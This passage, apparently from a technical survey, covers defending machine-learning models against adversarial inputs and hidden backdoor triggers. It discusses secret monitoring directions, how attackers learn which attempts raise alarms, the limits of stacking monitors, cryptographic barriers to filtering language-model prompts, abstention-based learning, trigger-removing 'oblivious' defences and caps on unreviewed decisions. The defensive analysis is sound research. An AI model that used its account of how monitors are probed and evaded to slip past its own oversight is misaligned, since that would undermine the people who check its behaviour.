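One response is to hide the score. In the example with 1,000 features, the operator could track ten secret random directions instead of ten known features. An attacker who knew the method but not the directions would do no better than chance at avoiding them, so a shift of 3 standard deviations would again show up as about 0.3. Secrecy does not help with rare inputs, and an attacker who can see which attempts raise alarms may gradually learn what the monitor measures. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018), which proposes a classifier with a secret key, also warns that the key may not be easy to keep secret.

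In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) analyse a defender who publishes the model and the rule for flagging inputs but keeps a random string private. They prove that for every classification task learnable with a modest amount of computation, at least one of two things is true: an attacker with compute S can fool every defender with compute well below √S, or a defender with compute S can withstand every attacker with compute well below √S. The theorem does not establish which is true for a given task.

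The guarantee for the defender can also be weak. A defence succeeds if the model answers most of the attacker's inputs correctly or if the rule flags them at a different rate from natural inputs. In the settings that Gluch and colleagues tabulate, the guaranteed difference in rates is at most 0.001. They also construct tasks in which each input has many valid answers. For these tasks they prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that extra computation after the input arrives stops attackers that no fixed model with the same training budget could withstand.

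When several monitors are used, a shift goes undetected only if all of them miss it. In the two-variable example, tracking x as well as the size of the forecast error would catch both of the shifts in the table but still miss the change in the sign of the errors. Adding monitors also reduces the power of each one. With ten monitors and a Bonferroni correction, each needs about 70 percent more inputs to detect a given shift with 80 percent power. The extra monitors are worth using against accidental shifts, which are unlikely to leave ten different scores unchanged, but they are less useful against someone who knows all ten. For language models, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are computational barriers to filtering either prompts or responses without access to the model's internals.

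### Abstaining when the answer is uncertain

A model can also abstain when its past data do not determine the answer, whether or not the input is suspicious. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study this in a setting related to PQ learning, but with inputs arriving one at a time. Clean inputs come from a fixed distribution, and an adversary can insert any number of others. The learner predicts a label or abstains, and then sees the true label. Every wrong prediction counts as an error, but an abstention counts only if the input was clean.

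The learner never finds out which inputs the adversary inserted. Goel and colleagues call detecting a single outlier "nearly impossible", but their guarantee does not require it. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest guarantee of this kind so far. Its learner measures how much the rules that fit the labels seen so far could still disagree. For each new input, it calculates how much disagreement would remain after either label. If a lot would remain in both cases, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more, so each mistake reduces the disagreement by a constant factor, which limits the number of mistakes.

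If the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs, it makes at most

d · ln(1 + T) / ln(4/3)

mistakes on T inputs, and on average abstains needlessly at most twice. With a VC dimension of 10 and a million inputs, that allows about 480 mistakes, however many inputs the adversary inserts and even if it adapts to the learner's past answers.

If the learner does not know the clean distribution, the bounds on mistakes and needless abstentions are much higher. Blanchard and colleagues give a method that keeps each to around √(dT), ignoring constant factors, or roughly 3,000 in the same example. They also prove that no method can do substantially better for every class. In this version, the adversary must fix its inputs in advance.

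Both guarantees assume that the true labels follow a rule in the learner's hypothesis class, so they protect against an adversary but not against misspecification. They also allow some mistakes on inputs the adversary picks, which is unacceptable if a single mistake would be catastrophic.

### Limiting what one input can do

Some defences reduce the effect of an input chosen by an attacker without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues average a model's predictions over random noise added to the input, so a small change to the input can't alter the result much. This works if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change. An attacker who knows the noise level can plan a larger change, and too much noise makes the predictions inaccurate.

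*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how to remove triggers by never running the model directly on the input the attacker chose. The paper compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without first finding them. Its simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts but is wrong on a random 15 percent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u, then y − u, and then the sum of the two results. Each try fails at most 45 percent of the time, so a majority vote over many tries is almost always right, even if the program always gets x + y wrong when given x and y directly.

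The same idea works for prediction when the true relation between input and outcome has a suitable structure, such as being close to linear or polynomial. The operator doesn't need to assume anything about the model, which may come from an attacker, but must know the form of the true relation. Uncertainty about that form was one reason for monitoring.

Capping the consequences of each decision requires no such knowledge. Suppose the bank's classifier can approve loans of up to $10,000 without human review, and one application a day exploits a trigger. The bank loses at most $10,000 a day, no matter who planted the trigger or how well they hid it. But if defaults take a year to appear, the total could reach $3.65 million before the bank has any evidence. Limiting total unreviewed lending would reduce that figure, but once the bank reached the limit, honest applicants would also have to wait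 for human review.
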